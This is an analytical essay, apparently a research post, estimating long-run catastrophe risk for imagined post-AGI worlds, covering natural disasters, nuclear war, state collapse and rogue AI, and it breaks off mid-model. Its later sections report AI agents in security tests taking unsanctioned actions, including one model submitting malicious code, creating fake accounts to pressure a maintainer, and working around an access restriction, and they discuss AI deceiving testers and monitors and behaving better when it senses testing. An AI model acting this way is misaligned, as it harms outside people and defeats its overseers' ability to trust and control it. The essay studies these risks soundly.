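The heads of AI companies have mostly written about benefits. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) argues that powerful AI could compress a century of scientific and social progress into five to ten years. He expects cures for most diseases, better treatment of mental illness and faster growth in poor countries, and he thinks AI could strengthen democracy. He makes all of this conditional on the risks having been dealt with.

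*The Gentle Singularity* (2025), by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, is mostly about the period up to 2035. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear and society to adapt. He proposes first solving the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably pursue what people want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. This plan treats alignment as a stage to complete before superintelligence is widely released, but society would still have to deal every year with anyone who wanted to misuse it.

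Calendar time may be the wrong measure of exposure to danger in Amodei's decade-long scenario, because some risks come with new inventions, however quickly the inventions arrive. Suppose each year's worth of progress at the ordinary pace brings a 0.1 percent chance of an ending event. A century of such progress then brings a risk of nearly 10 percent. If that progress happens within ten years, the hazard rate for the decade is about 1 percent a year.

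The world imagined in Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) has no end date. Bostrom supposes that people have developed superintelligence safely and governed it well, and that technology has reached maturity. He then asks what would give life meaning once machines could do everything better. Assuming a good outcome is reasonable in a philosophical book, but it limits what readers can take from the phrase "a solved world" in the subtitle. If the hazard rate in that world were above zero, its people would still have one serious unsolved problem, although Bostrom could fairly reply that the machines would guard against it better than they would.

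*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a month-by-month forecast with two endings. In the "race" ending, AI wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, researchers discover in time that their best system has goals of its own, go back to a more transparent design, and later reach a deal with China. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they aim to predict accurately and are not recommending either course.

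*AI 2027* describes its method as repeatedly asking what would happen next, without steering towards a particular ending. That applies best to the race ending, which was written first. The other branch was added to show a more hopeful outcome as well. Like the contest entries, it was therefore written by looking for a path to a good result.

The AI 2027 outcome in which people succeed in aligning AI is also not very good. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, explains in *Introducing AI 2027* that power then falls by default to a few dozen technology magnates and members of the US executive branch. He expects this group to be too divided to become "crushingly dictatorial", but thinks "technofeudalism" would be a fair name for its rule. In the scenario, people begin to settle space around 2030.

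The division among the rulers acts as a safeguard in this scenario, so it would have to last. If there were a 1 percent chance each year that one faction permanently defeated the others, the chance that the group was still divided after a century would be 37 percent. Alexander makes no claim about a century. But a reader who finds the ending tolerable because nobody has absolute power is relying on a condition that has held for only a few years in the scenario.

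*First look* (Axios, 2026) describes a plan for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown". Several companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of the single year that the plan's proponents fear it would take on the present course. They think the extra time would make it easier to keep control of AI and would give governments a chance to respond to job losses and concentrated power.

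A slower transition is safer only if it lowers the yearly risk enough to offset the extra years. Suppose a rushed transition takes one year and carries a 10 percent chance of an ending event. A ten-year transition is safer only if its average risk stays below about 1.05 percent a year. The case for slowing down looks strong if most of the danger lies in building a superintelligence before anyone understands how to give it the right goals, because more research might prevent that mistake. It looks weaker if the danger comes from half-understood systems already in use, or from countries cheating on the agreement, because those risks last as long as the slowdown does.

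### Long-run visions and the missing transition

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, covers proposals more abstract than any of these. It sorts them into five overlapping clusters, treats the clusters as ingredients that people could combine, and lists the assumptions each one needs. Many of those assumptions are about continuing risk, though the survey does not use the term.

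In the first cluster, abundance makes peace attractive. When everyone is rich, taking a neighbour's share is not worth the danger, and AI agents make it easier to negotiate. This works if people care less about each additional gain as they get richer. It fails for anyone who wants unlimited resources or status, which stays scarce even amid abundance. Defence must also continue to cost less than attack. An invention that reversed this balance could undo the arrangement in any year, even long after its founding.

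Liberal pluralism lets communities live by different values and protects everyone's right to leave. Enforcing that right requires someone strong enough to make any community, including one run by a superintelligence, let its members go, and nobody can leave the enforcer's own jurisdiction. Ordinary states have the same problem on a smaller scale, as the survey's author notes. Over centuries, the risk depends on the yearly chance that the enforcer itself becomes a tyrant.

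A third group of proposals would postpone permanent decisions while humanity spends a period, perhaps a long one, working out what it values. Supporters generally want existential security first. The survey describes this as a paradox, because making existential risk negligible would probably require irreversible choices about AI, world government and space, which are the choices people were supposed to reflect on. Waiting is also risky if the hazard has not fallen. At a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, a thousand-year reflection has only a 37 percent chance of reaching its end.

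In a "cosmic bargain," humanity accepts a limited part of the universe and AI systems take the rest. The deal has to hold over cosmological timescales, and the weaker party would have no obvious way to enforce it. An AI might still honor the deal if a reputation for keeping promises to weak partners were useful elsewhere. The survey describes this as possible but hard to verify.

In the remaining cluster, AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The best-known version is "coherent extrapolated volition", proposed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. His protections include a "Last Judge" who could veto the result and a design that stops visibly when it cannot find enough agreement. These protections are strongest before the process has changed the world. The AI's conclusions would be hard to check, and the protections themselves have to work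 as intended, according to the survey.

The survey mainly criticizes positive visions because they "tend to lack a theory of transition". They describe a stable arrangement but skip the period in which AI is automating its own research, the tools for cooperation are unfinished and power can still be seized. The author thinks most bad outcomes are concentrated in that period, and that a final contest for power could ruin any of the visions before it began. The author also doubts the company leaders' hopes that a world could cure cancer, solve energy and otherwise stay as it is, since somebody would push further.

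The contest entries are a partial exception, because the rules required a timeline for every year from 2022. Entrants therefore had to invent a transition, and several described one in detail. However, their timelines could stop five years after AGI, while the visions in the survey are about the long run and mostly leave out how it begins. There is little in either group about how a society gets through the years in between, such as its fiftieth or three-hundredth year after AGI.

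The complaint about transitions is fair for anyone deciding what to do now, but a good theory of transition would not be enough to show that a vision is stable. If the author is right that the danger is concentrated at the beginning, the annual risk of catastrophe will be lower afterwards. But even if it fell from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, the world would probably not last two centuries.

### What a short horizon can test

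The table lists the dated depictions, with *Deep Utopia* for comparison. The last column gives the constant hazard rate at which a world would have an even chance of getting through the period.

| Depiction | Period | Disasters or near misses | Main safeguard | Highest yearly rate for an even chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *To Light* | 2022 to 2045 | Alarming tests of unreleased AI | Tests before release; worldwide AI alliance | 3% |
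| *Core Central* | 2022 to 2045 | Runaway AI scares; standoffs over autonomous weapons | One central AI, with an agency to check it | 3% |
| *Peace Through Prophecy* | 2022 to 2045 | Accidental near-war in 2038 | Wiser governments; a single AI project | 3% |
| *Hall of Mirrors* | 2022 to 2045 | Collapse of the dollar; weakened governments | Quarantine of the only AGI | 3% |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | None | Taken as given | 13% to 7% |
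| *The Gentle Singularity* | 2025 to about 2035 | Job losses | Alignment first, then wide access | 7% |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | 2025 to about 2030 | Misaligned AI, caught in time | More transparent AI; deal with China | 13% |
| Verified slowdown | About 10 years | None (a plan) | International agreement with verification | 7% |
| *Deep Utopia* | No end date | None | Taken as given | Depends on the period |

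These are very high rates. A world with a 3 percent chance of an ending event every year would still reach the end of the contest's 23-year timeline half the time. At 1 percent a year, it would do so 79 percent of the time. The contest was an even weaker test than these figures suggest, because AGI needed to exist for only the last five years. A world with a rate of 1 percent has a 95 percent chance of surviving five years.

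Reaching 2045 would hardly help anyone tell a safe world from a dangerous one. Suppose the annual risk of catastrophe is 1 percent in the dangerous world and 0.01 percent in the safe one. The chance of getting through 23 years is then about 79 percent in the dangerous world and 99.8 percent in the safe one. People who began by thinking the two equally likely should, after 23 years without a catastrophe, be about 56 percent confident that they were in the safe world.

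Fictional societies with longer histories require a much lower yearly risk of catastrophe. For an even chance of surviving as long as it has, Banks's Culture needs a yearly risk of about 1 in 13,000. Diaspar, the city in Arthur C. Clarke's *The City and the Stars*, has lasted about a billion years and would need a yearly risk of roughly 1 in 1.4 billion.

### When luck is a defence

The good post-AGI worlds in the table mostly do not depend on a hazard rate close to zero. They require only that the world survive for five to 23 years, which it could easily do at rates that would be disastrous in the long run. Their calm endings therefore imply little about the future after the story ends, though the works may not make this clear.

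The critic has a better case against a story set centuries later. At a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, about one in 150 worlds lasts 500 years. The author can reply that the story follows one of those worlds, and that readers do not usually object to a war novel because its hero was unlikely to survive.

A world that survived by luck should still have had near misses, though. Suppose there are ten near misses for every event that ends a world. A world with a 1 percent annual hazard rate should then have had around fifty near misses in 500 years, and the chance that it had none is negligible. If an author describes five centuries without any, luck is a poor explanation, and the hazard rate in that world must be low. The exception is danger that arrives without warning. An AI that hid its intentions until it was certain to win would produce no near misses, so a quiet history is little evidence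 against that threat.

Some of the contest's winners use the defence openly. Vassar told the Future of Life Institute that *Hall of Mirrors* is close to a best case. He said the system he describes has a more than 70 percent chance, perhaps more than 80 percent, of falling apart well before it reaches the state he depicts. Spread evenly over the 23 years, that is a yearly chance of collapse between 5 and 7 percent. This is not quite a hazard rate, because some of those collapses might be setbacks. Wagner also thinks the real world is unlikely to be as fortunate as *Peace Through Prophecy*, and he does not want the story to make anyone relax about AI.

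Vassar imagines that if his world did reach 2045, it would be stable for a pretty long time, except for the risk from the AGI. Luck cannot support that claim, and the exception covers the main danger. The world would be stable only as long as Siren stayed quarantined.

The organisers said the worlds were not predictions, which allows for luck, but they also hoped that these "detailed roadmaps" would inspire real efforts to steer technology. Readers can enjoy a story in which people survive great danger by luck without wanting to take the same risks. Some readers may not notice the difference, particularly with an entry as sober as *Core Central*. Wagner, in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, says it feels like a "consensus optimistic baseline scenario", the kind of future history that might appear in a UN report.

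A plan has to account for the odds of catastrophe, because the people who carry it out can't choose the outcome. The verified slowdown would require governments to accept a decade of delay, so the case for it has to show that the delay lowers the total risk. Forecasters need to address the odds too. Kokotajlo and colleagues can present the slowdown ending as one of many possible futures, but a reader deciding whether to hope for it also needs to know how probable it is.

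Amodei and Bostrom instead make conditional claims. The claim that AI would cure most diseases if the risks were under control can be true even if such control is unlikely. But the condition needs to be compatible with the benefits. If the speed of progress that produces the cures also makes AI much harder to keep safe, a world with both the cures and the safety may be less likely than Amodei's essay or Bostrom's book suggests.

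Supporters of several visions in the survey describe them as stable or lasting, and these claims need the most justification. In the abundance cluster, for instance, cheap defence makes cooperation durable. A supporter would have to explain why defence would stay ahead of attack through every later change in technology, or how society would recover if defence fell behind for a year.

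## Accidents, natural disasters and renewed war

A society that had solved every problem with its AI systems could still lose everything to an asteroid, a laboratory accident or a war. Natural disasters are the easiest of these risks to quantify because people have lived with them for so long.

### Natural extinction

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates how high the natural extinction rate could be from how long humanity has survived. This method doesn't require past human extinctions to count or a complete list of natural hazards. Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the natural extinction rate were 1 in 14,000 a year, a species would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long, so a rate that high is almost ruled out. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten, so the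 evidence against that rate is weaker.

A longer history gives a tighter limit:

| Track record | Rate that leaves a one-in-a-million chance of lasting so long | Rate that leaves a one-in-ten chance | Chance of lasting another 500 years at the rate in the third column |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modern humans, 200,000 years | 1 in 14,000 a year | 1 in 87,000 | 99.4% |
| Modern humans, using older fossils, 315,000 years | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 99.6% |
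| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 99.94% |

These rates are upper limits, and the true rate could be much lower.

Scientists can only exist in a species that has lasted long enough to produce them, so they might find a long history behind them however dangerous the world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test whether this undermines their limits on the extinction rate by adding a step, such as the origin of language, that humans must pass before anyone can study the past. If the step happens at random, the limits loosen by less than a factor of two, however slow the step is. This is because, at a high extinction rate, the few lineages that produced scientists would mostly have done so quickly, and their scientists would find a short history. The limits fail only if producing scientists takes a nearly fixed and very long time. That seems unlikely, because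 some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

The geological record fits these limits. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit Earth about once every six million years, and the huge lava floods linked to mass extinctions occur once every 20 to 30 million years. Super-eruptions, which are smaller, may occur about once every 17,000 years, but humans survived the worst of the past two million years. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, reports that a Lancet commission on threats to health left asteroids and supervolcanoes off its list because they were too unlikely to matter before 2100.

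These limits apply only to extinction, however, and most of the track record comes from foragers, who had no civilization to lose. An eruption that foragers could survive might ruin a society that depended on harvests and power grids. If one super-eruption in ten would permanently destroy a good post-AGI order, and one occurs every 17,000 years on average, super-eruptions would add 1 in 170,000 a year to the hazard rate. For a world to have a 90 percent chance of lasting 500 years, its total hazard rate can be at most about 1 in 4,700 a year. Even this pessimistic guess would account for less than 3 percent of that.

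People can also make natural hazards worse. A government might mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack, and modern travel can spread a disease that would once have died out locally. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that a natural disease would carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year only if modern conditions had multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, and perhaps by 870. In that case, human activity would account for most of the risk.

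In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997), a cosmic disaster strikes a long-stable society. Around the year 3000, many of humanity's descendants live as software in well-protected computers, while others still have bodies and live on Earth. Two neutron stars about a hundred light years away are orbiting each other. By the physics of the day, they should not collide for millions of years, but they collide almost at once, and the burst of gamma rays wrecks Earth's biosphere. Nearly everyone with a body dies, but the software citizens survive. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an estimate of one dangerous gamma-ray burst in 170 million years, so a society that met one within its first thousand years would be very unlucky. Any hazard rate for this world depends on whose way of life has to survive, because the burst is an ending event for the people with bodies but a setback for those in computers.

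### Accidents with new inventions

A track record is much less reassuring when the danger is new. Eighty-one years have passed since the last nuclear attack. By the one-in-ten standard in the table, that record counts only against rates above about 2.8 percent a year, and at that rate a world would have less than a one in a million chance of avoiding a nuclear attack for 500 years. A technology invented three centuries after AGI will start with no record at all. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add that a century ago, extinction through nuclear weapons or climate change might have seemed extremely implausible. People living in peace 300 years after AGI would be in the same position regarding technologies invented a century later.

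For engineered diseases, the best substitute for a record is a survey of informed guesses. In 2022 a forecasting tournament brought together specialists in catastrophic risks and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on short-term predictions. Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, uses the results in his analysis of whether faster science is worth its dangers (Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*). One question asked for the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster put it at 0.25 percent by 2030, 1.5 percent by 2050 and 4 percent by 2100. The specialists' medians were 1.22, 8 and 10.25 percent. These imply the following yearly rates:

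| Period | Superforecasters | Specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 to 2030 | 0.03% | 0.14% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.06% | 0.36% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The specialists' rate rises and then drops to a seventh of its peak, which is consistent with a time of perils. The drop is not strong evidence of one, though, because people may fail to scale up their answers for distant dates.

 

The two groups also disagree much more about the worst case. Clancy estimates that the specialists put the yearly risk of extinction 140 times as high as the superforecasters do. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing good arguments, did little to close such gaps.

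AGI could raise or lower the rate. Clancy cites research by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who found that the main obstacle to making biological weapons has been the difficulty of the laboratory work, more than access to materials. If everyone could consult an AGI with expert knowledge, that obstacle would shrink unless the AGI refused to help. The same expertise would speed up vaccine development and the detection of new diseases. The mathematician John von Neumann warned in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques are too closely related for a society to ban only the dangerous research. He thought attempts to keep military science separate from open science worked for perhaps five years.

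Each new physics experiment carries its own risk, so the survival formula has to count experiments instead of years. One risky experiment a decade, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, would add up to a risk of about 0.5 percent over 500 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that in such a model, which they compare to Russian roulette, running the same experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, while stagnation can lower it by avoiding the advanced experiments altogether. A static utopia would therefore face little risk from experiments, although any constant yearly risk would eventually doom it.

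Physicists argued that the Large Hadron Collider was safe because cosmic rays have been striking Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years without harm. That argument does not cover an experiment with no natural counterpart, such as the one in Egan's *Schild's Ladder* (2002). About twenty thousand years from now, researchers create a new kind of vacuum that they expect to vanish in a tiny fraction of a second. They rely on a theory that has passed every test for thousands of years, but all of those tests took place in ordinary space. The new vacuum expands at half the speed of light and swallows one inhabited system after another. Settling more of the galaxy would not remove this danger.

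### Nuclear war and the long peace

Experts on nuclear weapons have been guessing at the chance of war for decades. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least ten million people by 2045. The median expert said 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent, or roughly 0.25 and 0.05 percent a year. They also collected earlier surveys:

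| Survey | Event | Yearly rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 0.68% (experts) |
| 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 2.2% (experts) |
| 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 0.11% (experts), 0.05% (superforecasters) |
| 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill ten million people by 2045 | 0.25% (experts), 0.05% (superforecasters) |

Much of the spread comes from differences in the questions, since the use of a single bomb is more likely than a war that kills hundreds of millions. But the experts and superforecasters of 2024 answered the same question and differed fivefold. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting nuclear escalation risks* (2025) treats such disagreement as a rough measure of how uncertain these forecasts are. Over 500 years, the chance of avoiding a war on that scale is 29 percent at the experts' rate and 78 percent at the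 superforecasters' rate.

The median expert thought that six practical policy measures, including a secure network for leaders to communicate in a crisis, would together halve the risk, which may not be enough. But the experts gave the network only a 15 percent chance of adoption.

The risk of nuclear war is concentrated in crises. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) notes that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at one in three. In 2022, American agencies put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons at 50 percent if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. If a tenth of nuclear wars were unrecoverable, one crisis with the odds Kennedy gave would carry a 3.3 percent chance of an unrecoverable war. That is nearly a third of the total risk a world can run over 500 years and still have a 90 percent chance of lasting.

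The "long peace", the absence of war between great powers since 1945, supports a more hopeful reading of history. If something fundamental changed then, a peaceful post-AGI world might only have to preserve that change. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested whether there was such a change using a model from Lewis Fry Richardson, a pioneer of the statistics of war. In Richardson's model, the chance that a new war begins is the same every year, and most wars are small but a few are enormous. Clauset took the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, kept their dates, and gave each one a size drawn at random from the historical list. He repeated this many times to simulate histories in which nothing changed in 1945.

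In the real history, a large war (one with more than about 26,600 battle deaths) began every 6.2 years on average up to 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. The decline could be luck, since 62 percent of the imaginary histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful. The post-war pattern would have to continue for about another century before it could be clearly distinguished from luck. Under the same model, a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War happens about once in 161 years, which is a chance of 0.6 percent a year.

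Clauset accepts that the way wars arise may have changed, but argues that any change cannot have been dramatic. His test leaves out nearly everything historians know about the period. In Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, he allows that a model with information about who fought, where and why might need less time to detect a change. Still, other statisticians have reached similar conclusions. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of prediction methods, cites Cirillo and Taleb, who found that the gaps between wars are long enough to make a few peaceful decades statistically meaningless. The review also quotes an earlier writer who marvelled at his country's nearly forty years of peace, then added that it had just ended.

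*Conflict trends* (Rustad 2026) counts 65 active conflicts involving states in 2025, the most since 1946. Conflicts between states rose from four to eight. Most of these conflicts are far smaller than the wars relevant to catastrophic risk.

Peace between two countries may become more stable the longer it lasts. In *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval*, Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023) found that the gaps between conflicts in the same pair of states follow a power law. This means the yearly chance of renewed fighting is roughly inversely proportional to the time since the last conflict, so after a hundred years it is about a tenth of what it was after ten. Part of this decline may occur because the pairs most prone to conflict fight again early, so those still at peace after a long time tend to be the less conflict-prone ones. Even with this decline, the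 yearly risks add up without limit, so a pair of states that followed the law forever would eventually fight again.

A fictional world with five centuries of peace would easily pass Clauset's test. If wars on the scale of the Second World War still occurred once every 161 years on average, the chance of seeing none in 500 years would be under 5 percent. Such a world has almost certainly changed in some way that makes war less likely, and its author should explain that change.

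### How long states last

States also end without world wars. In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), Samuel Arbesman studied empires spanning more than three thousand years and found that their chance of collapse did not depend on their age. They lasted about 220 years on average, which is a collapse rate of 0.45 percent a year. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer and colleagues studied hundreds of premodern states and found that the risk rose steeply over about the first two centuries of a state's existence, then levelled off.

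These results suggest that an old society can still be fragile. Long survival is evidence of a low rate of collapse only if the rate has not been rising, and in Scheffer's data it did rise. He and his colleagues list several possible causes, including growing inequality, environmental damage and institutions that enrich a few people at everyone else's expense. AGI might fix the environmental damage, but it could easily make the inequality worse.

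The collapse rates of past empires are a poor guide to the risk after AGI, because the fall of an empire was seldom an ending event. Its people usually went on farming and paying taxes under new rulers. If a world government after AGI collapsed as often as Arbesman's empires did, its people would need to recover from all but about one in 21 collapses to have a 90 percent chance of keeping a good order for 500 years. Recovering from the fall of the only government may be much harder than recovering from the fall of one empire among many.

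### Whether abundance would end war

The main reason to expect fewer wars after AGI is wealth, because people who are already rich have little to gain from conquest. The strength of this argument depends on how quickly extra wealth stops mattering to the people who start wars.

The table gives the highest chance of death a leader would accept in a war that would double his wealth if he won and kill him if he lost. His wealth, c, is measured in multiples of bare subsistence, and death has a value of zero. If the value of wealth is ln(c), every doubling is worth the same to him. If it is 1 − 1/c, he has nearly all the value wealth can give him once he is well above subsistence.

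| Wealth | Every doubling worth the same | Value levels off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times subsistence | 23% | 5% |
| 1,000 times | 9% | 0.05% |
| 1,000,000 times | 5% | 0.00005% |

Abundance makes the second leader almost perfectly peaceful. The first leader, a million times richer than a subsistence farmer, would still accept a 1 in 20 chance of death for another fortune. A peaceful majority isn't enough to rule out war if someone like the first leader can start one.

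A holy city, like status, stays scarce amid abundance, because growth does not create a second one. Rivals could take turns with a sacred site or draw lots for it, but many believers would refuse to accept losing. People also have a reason to fight before abundance arrives if they expect the division of power at the start of the boom to become permanent, or if they don't believe the promised wealth will reach them.

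The evidence on whether economic ties prevent war is mixed. According to one theory, a state is less likely to attack a country if it trades heavily with that country's allies. Choi (2024), in *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?*, notes that the theory's author had tested it only on disputes short of war, and finds no effect when testing it on wars. Abundance is not the same as trade, but the result is a reason not to assume that whatever reduces small disputes will also prevent wars.

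The biggest weakness of the argument is that leaders already have very strong reasons to avoid nuclear war. Bunn observes that deterrence makes a rational decision to start one hard to imagine, and that the danger comes largely from accidents, false information and crises that escalate against everyone's wishes. More wealth would make leaders keener to avoid such a war, but it would not stop false alarms from faulty warning systems. Preventing accidental war takes better machines and better communication, or perhaps treaties that AI systems enforce.

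### Recovery as a safeguard

A society that cannot prevent every war may still recover from nearly all of them. Suppose a post-AGI world has one great war every 200 years on average, slightly less often than Clauset's model gives for wars on the scale of the Second World War. If a tenth of these wars are unrecoverable, they add 0.05 percent a year to the hazard rate, and the world has a 78 percent chance of going 500 years without one. If only a hundredth are unrecoverable, the chance is about 98 percent. Preventing nine in ten of the wars, with a tenth of the rest still unrecoverable, would also give 98 percent and would save many more lives, but it may be harder.

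The 2022 tournament gives a rough idea of what share of catastrophes would be unrecoverable. Its specialists put the chance of extinction through nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55 percent, about a fifteenth of the chance they gave to nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity. For the superforecasters, the share was about a fiftieth. Such small shares make sense because, as *Extinction of the human species* explains, a catastrophe could cause extinction only if it killed virtually everyone across all the environments people live in and left any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

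Restoring a good society is harder than avoiding extinction, so a larger share of wars would permanently end a utopia than would end humanity. West Germany and Japan were prosperous democracies within a generation of their defeat in 1945, but they had help from countries with intact factories and governments. After a worldwide war, there might be no country able to help. Post-AGI technology could partly make up for the lack of outside help if machines and stored knowledge survived in enough places to allow quick rebuilding. It could also let the winner of a war hold power permanently, which would prevent the good society from returning even if the cities recovered.

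A society is also at risk while it recovers. If rebuilding takes 50 years and the hazard rate during that time is 0.2 percent a year, nearly 10 percent of recoveries will fail. If a society had cut the unrecoverable share of its wars to 1 percent, these failures would raise it back to about 10 percent. The speed of rebuilding therefore matters as much as the ability to rebuild, and stores of food, seeds and working machinery may improve a world's long-run odds more than their cost suggests.

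An author whose utopia survives by recovering from catastrophes should include those catastrophes in its history. If great wars occur on average once every 200 years, a world has only an 8 percent chance of going 500 years without one, and it would have two or three on average. Most imagined post-AGI utopias contain no such wars and no ruins, so recovery cannot explain their calm.

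## Rogue AI systems and values that drift over generations of AI

A society might use AI to prevent wars and laboratory accidents, but it would then depend on the AI remaining friendly. Many depictions assume that the founders solved the alignment problem, but that would ensure only that the systems they built were aligned. Somebody could still build a misaligned system 80 years later, out of carelessness or malice. The founders' systems would also eventually train their own replacements, which might have slightly different values. Even if every AI obeyed its owner, competition between owners could slowly leave most people with no say in how the world is run.

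### New systems that escape control

Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a year to build a powerful new AI system. Most are careful, some are careless and a few are malicious. If one attempt in a million produces a system that takes over because nobody manages to contain it, the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year. The world then has a 61 percent chance of lasting 500 years. For a 90 percent chance, containment could fail no more than about once in 4.7 million attempts.

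Attempts would probably become more common as computers got cheaper. If they grew by 2 percent a year from the same starting point, there would be about a billion over 500 years, and containment could fail in no more than about one in 9.5 billion. Reducing the number of attempts helps as much as containing them better. A merger of the leading AI projects, as in *Peace Through Prophecy*, would mean fewer attempts.

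A failure rate of one in a million is easier to imagine if several things have to go wrong together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists six: the system's goals are wrong, tests do not reveal this, technical limits do not contain the system, institutions do not restrain its use, people cannot stop it once it starts causing harm, and society cannot preserve or rebuild what matters. The analysis gives no probabilities, but if each failure independently happened one time in ten, all six would happen together one time in a million.

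Safeguards are unlikely to fail independently, since a system that can deceive its testers can probably deceive its monitors too. If one attempt in 10,000 exploited a flaw that defeats every safeguard at once, the risk per attempt would be 100 times the one-in-a-million figure for independent failures. With 1,000 attempts a year, the chance of at least one succeeding would be nearly 10 percent a year.

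Dependence on AI can also make an off switch less useful over time. The switch helps only if someone has noticed the problem, knows where all the copies are running and has the authority to shut them down, and if society can manage without the system. Two centuries after handing its power grid and hospitals to AI, a society might meet none of those conditions, even if the switch still worked.

But defenders would also have AI. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on how the arrival of AGI might go wrong, argues that well-intentioned groups could keep the upper hand in many conflicts if they had far more computing power than attackers and used it wisely. It argues this fairly confidently for computer security and less so for biological weapons. If it is right, containment depends partly on who owns the computers, and a utopia would have to preserve the defenders'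 advantage throughout its existence.

### Failure rates today

Present-day AI systems sometimes act outside the limits people set for them. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents exercises in breaking into simulated computer networks while the agents were connected to the real internet. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts, according to its technical report, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

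AI models did not reliably avoid actions they could identify as harmful. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the UK AISI exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would hurt real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, such as Claude working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Anthropic says the impact was minimal.

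The failure rate is therefore above zero, but its size depends almost entirely on what one counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access during a security test. The search found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems, or one in 47,000. A fourth case later turned up in transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases but no others as serious, or one in 120 million. Most of those transcripts presumably gave the model little opportunity for such access.

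None of these figures should be used in the containment model. If the nine-in-43 rate were the chance that an attempt ends the world, a society with 1,000 attempts a year would last a few days. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that its tests are deliberately permissive, with some safety filters switched off. An unsanctioned action is also very far from an irreversible takeover.

The systems will also change long before a century has passed, and it is unclear whether their behaviour is improving. Newer models behaved better when AISI and Anthropic investigated the incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether this is because the models were trained better or because they are more aware of being tested. If it is awareness, the improvement might disappear outside tests.

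Better testing would not fully solve this. To be even 90% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, testers would need about 2.3 million trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble the real situation, and nobody can safely give a superintelligence a real opportunity to take over the world.

Verbal estimates are even harder to extend over centuries. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that Anthropic's deployed models would contribute to a later catastrophe by acting on their own to be "very low, but not fully negligible". One person might use those words for a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and another for 1 in 100,000. Over 500 years, the first rate would give roughly a 39% chance of catastrophe and the second roughly 0.5%.

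### Values passed from one generation of AI to the next

Each generation of AI may help design, train and test the one that replaces it. If each handover has a 99.9 percent chance of preserving the values that matter, and any failure is permanent, the chance that those values survive 100 handovers is about 90 percent. After 1,000 handovers, it falls to about 37 percent.

The risk of drift depends on the number of handovers rather than the number of years. A society that replaced its AI every month would reach its thousandth handover in 83 years. If it did so every century, it would make only ten handovers in a millennium and would have a 99 percent chance of keeping its values over that time. A society could therefore reduce this risk by upgrading its AI less often, although old systems might be worse at containing newer ones built by others.

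The chain treats every handover as a complete success or a complete failure. In practice an AI might inherit values that are slightly wrong, and later generations might repair the error or make it worse. A simple model has two parts. Each handover adds a new error of size *d* and multiplies the error already present by a factor *g*:

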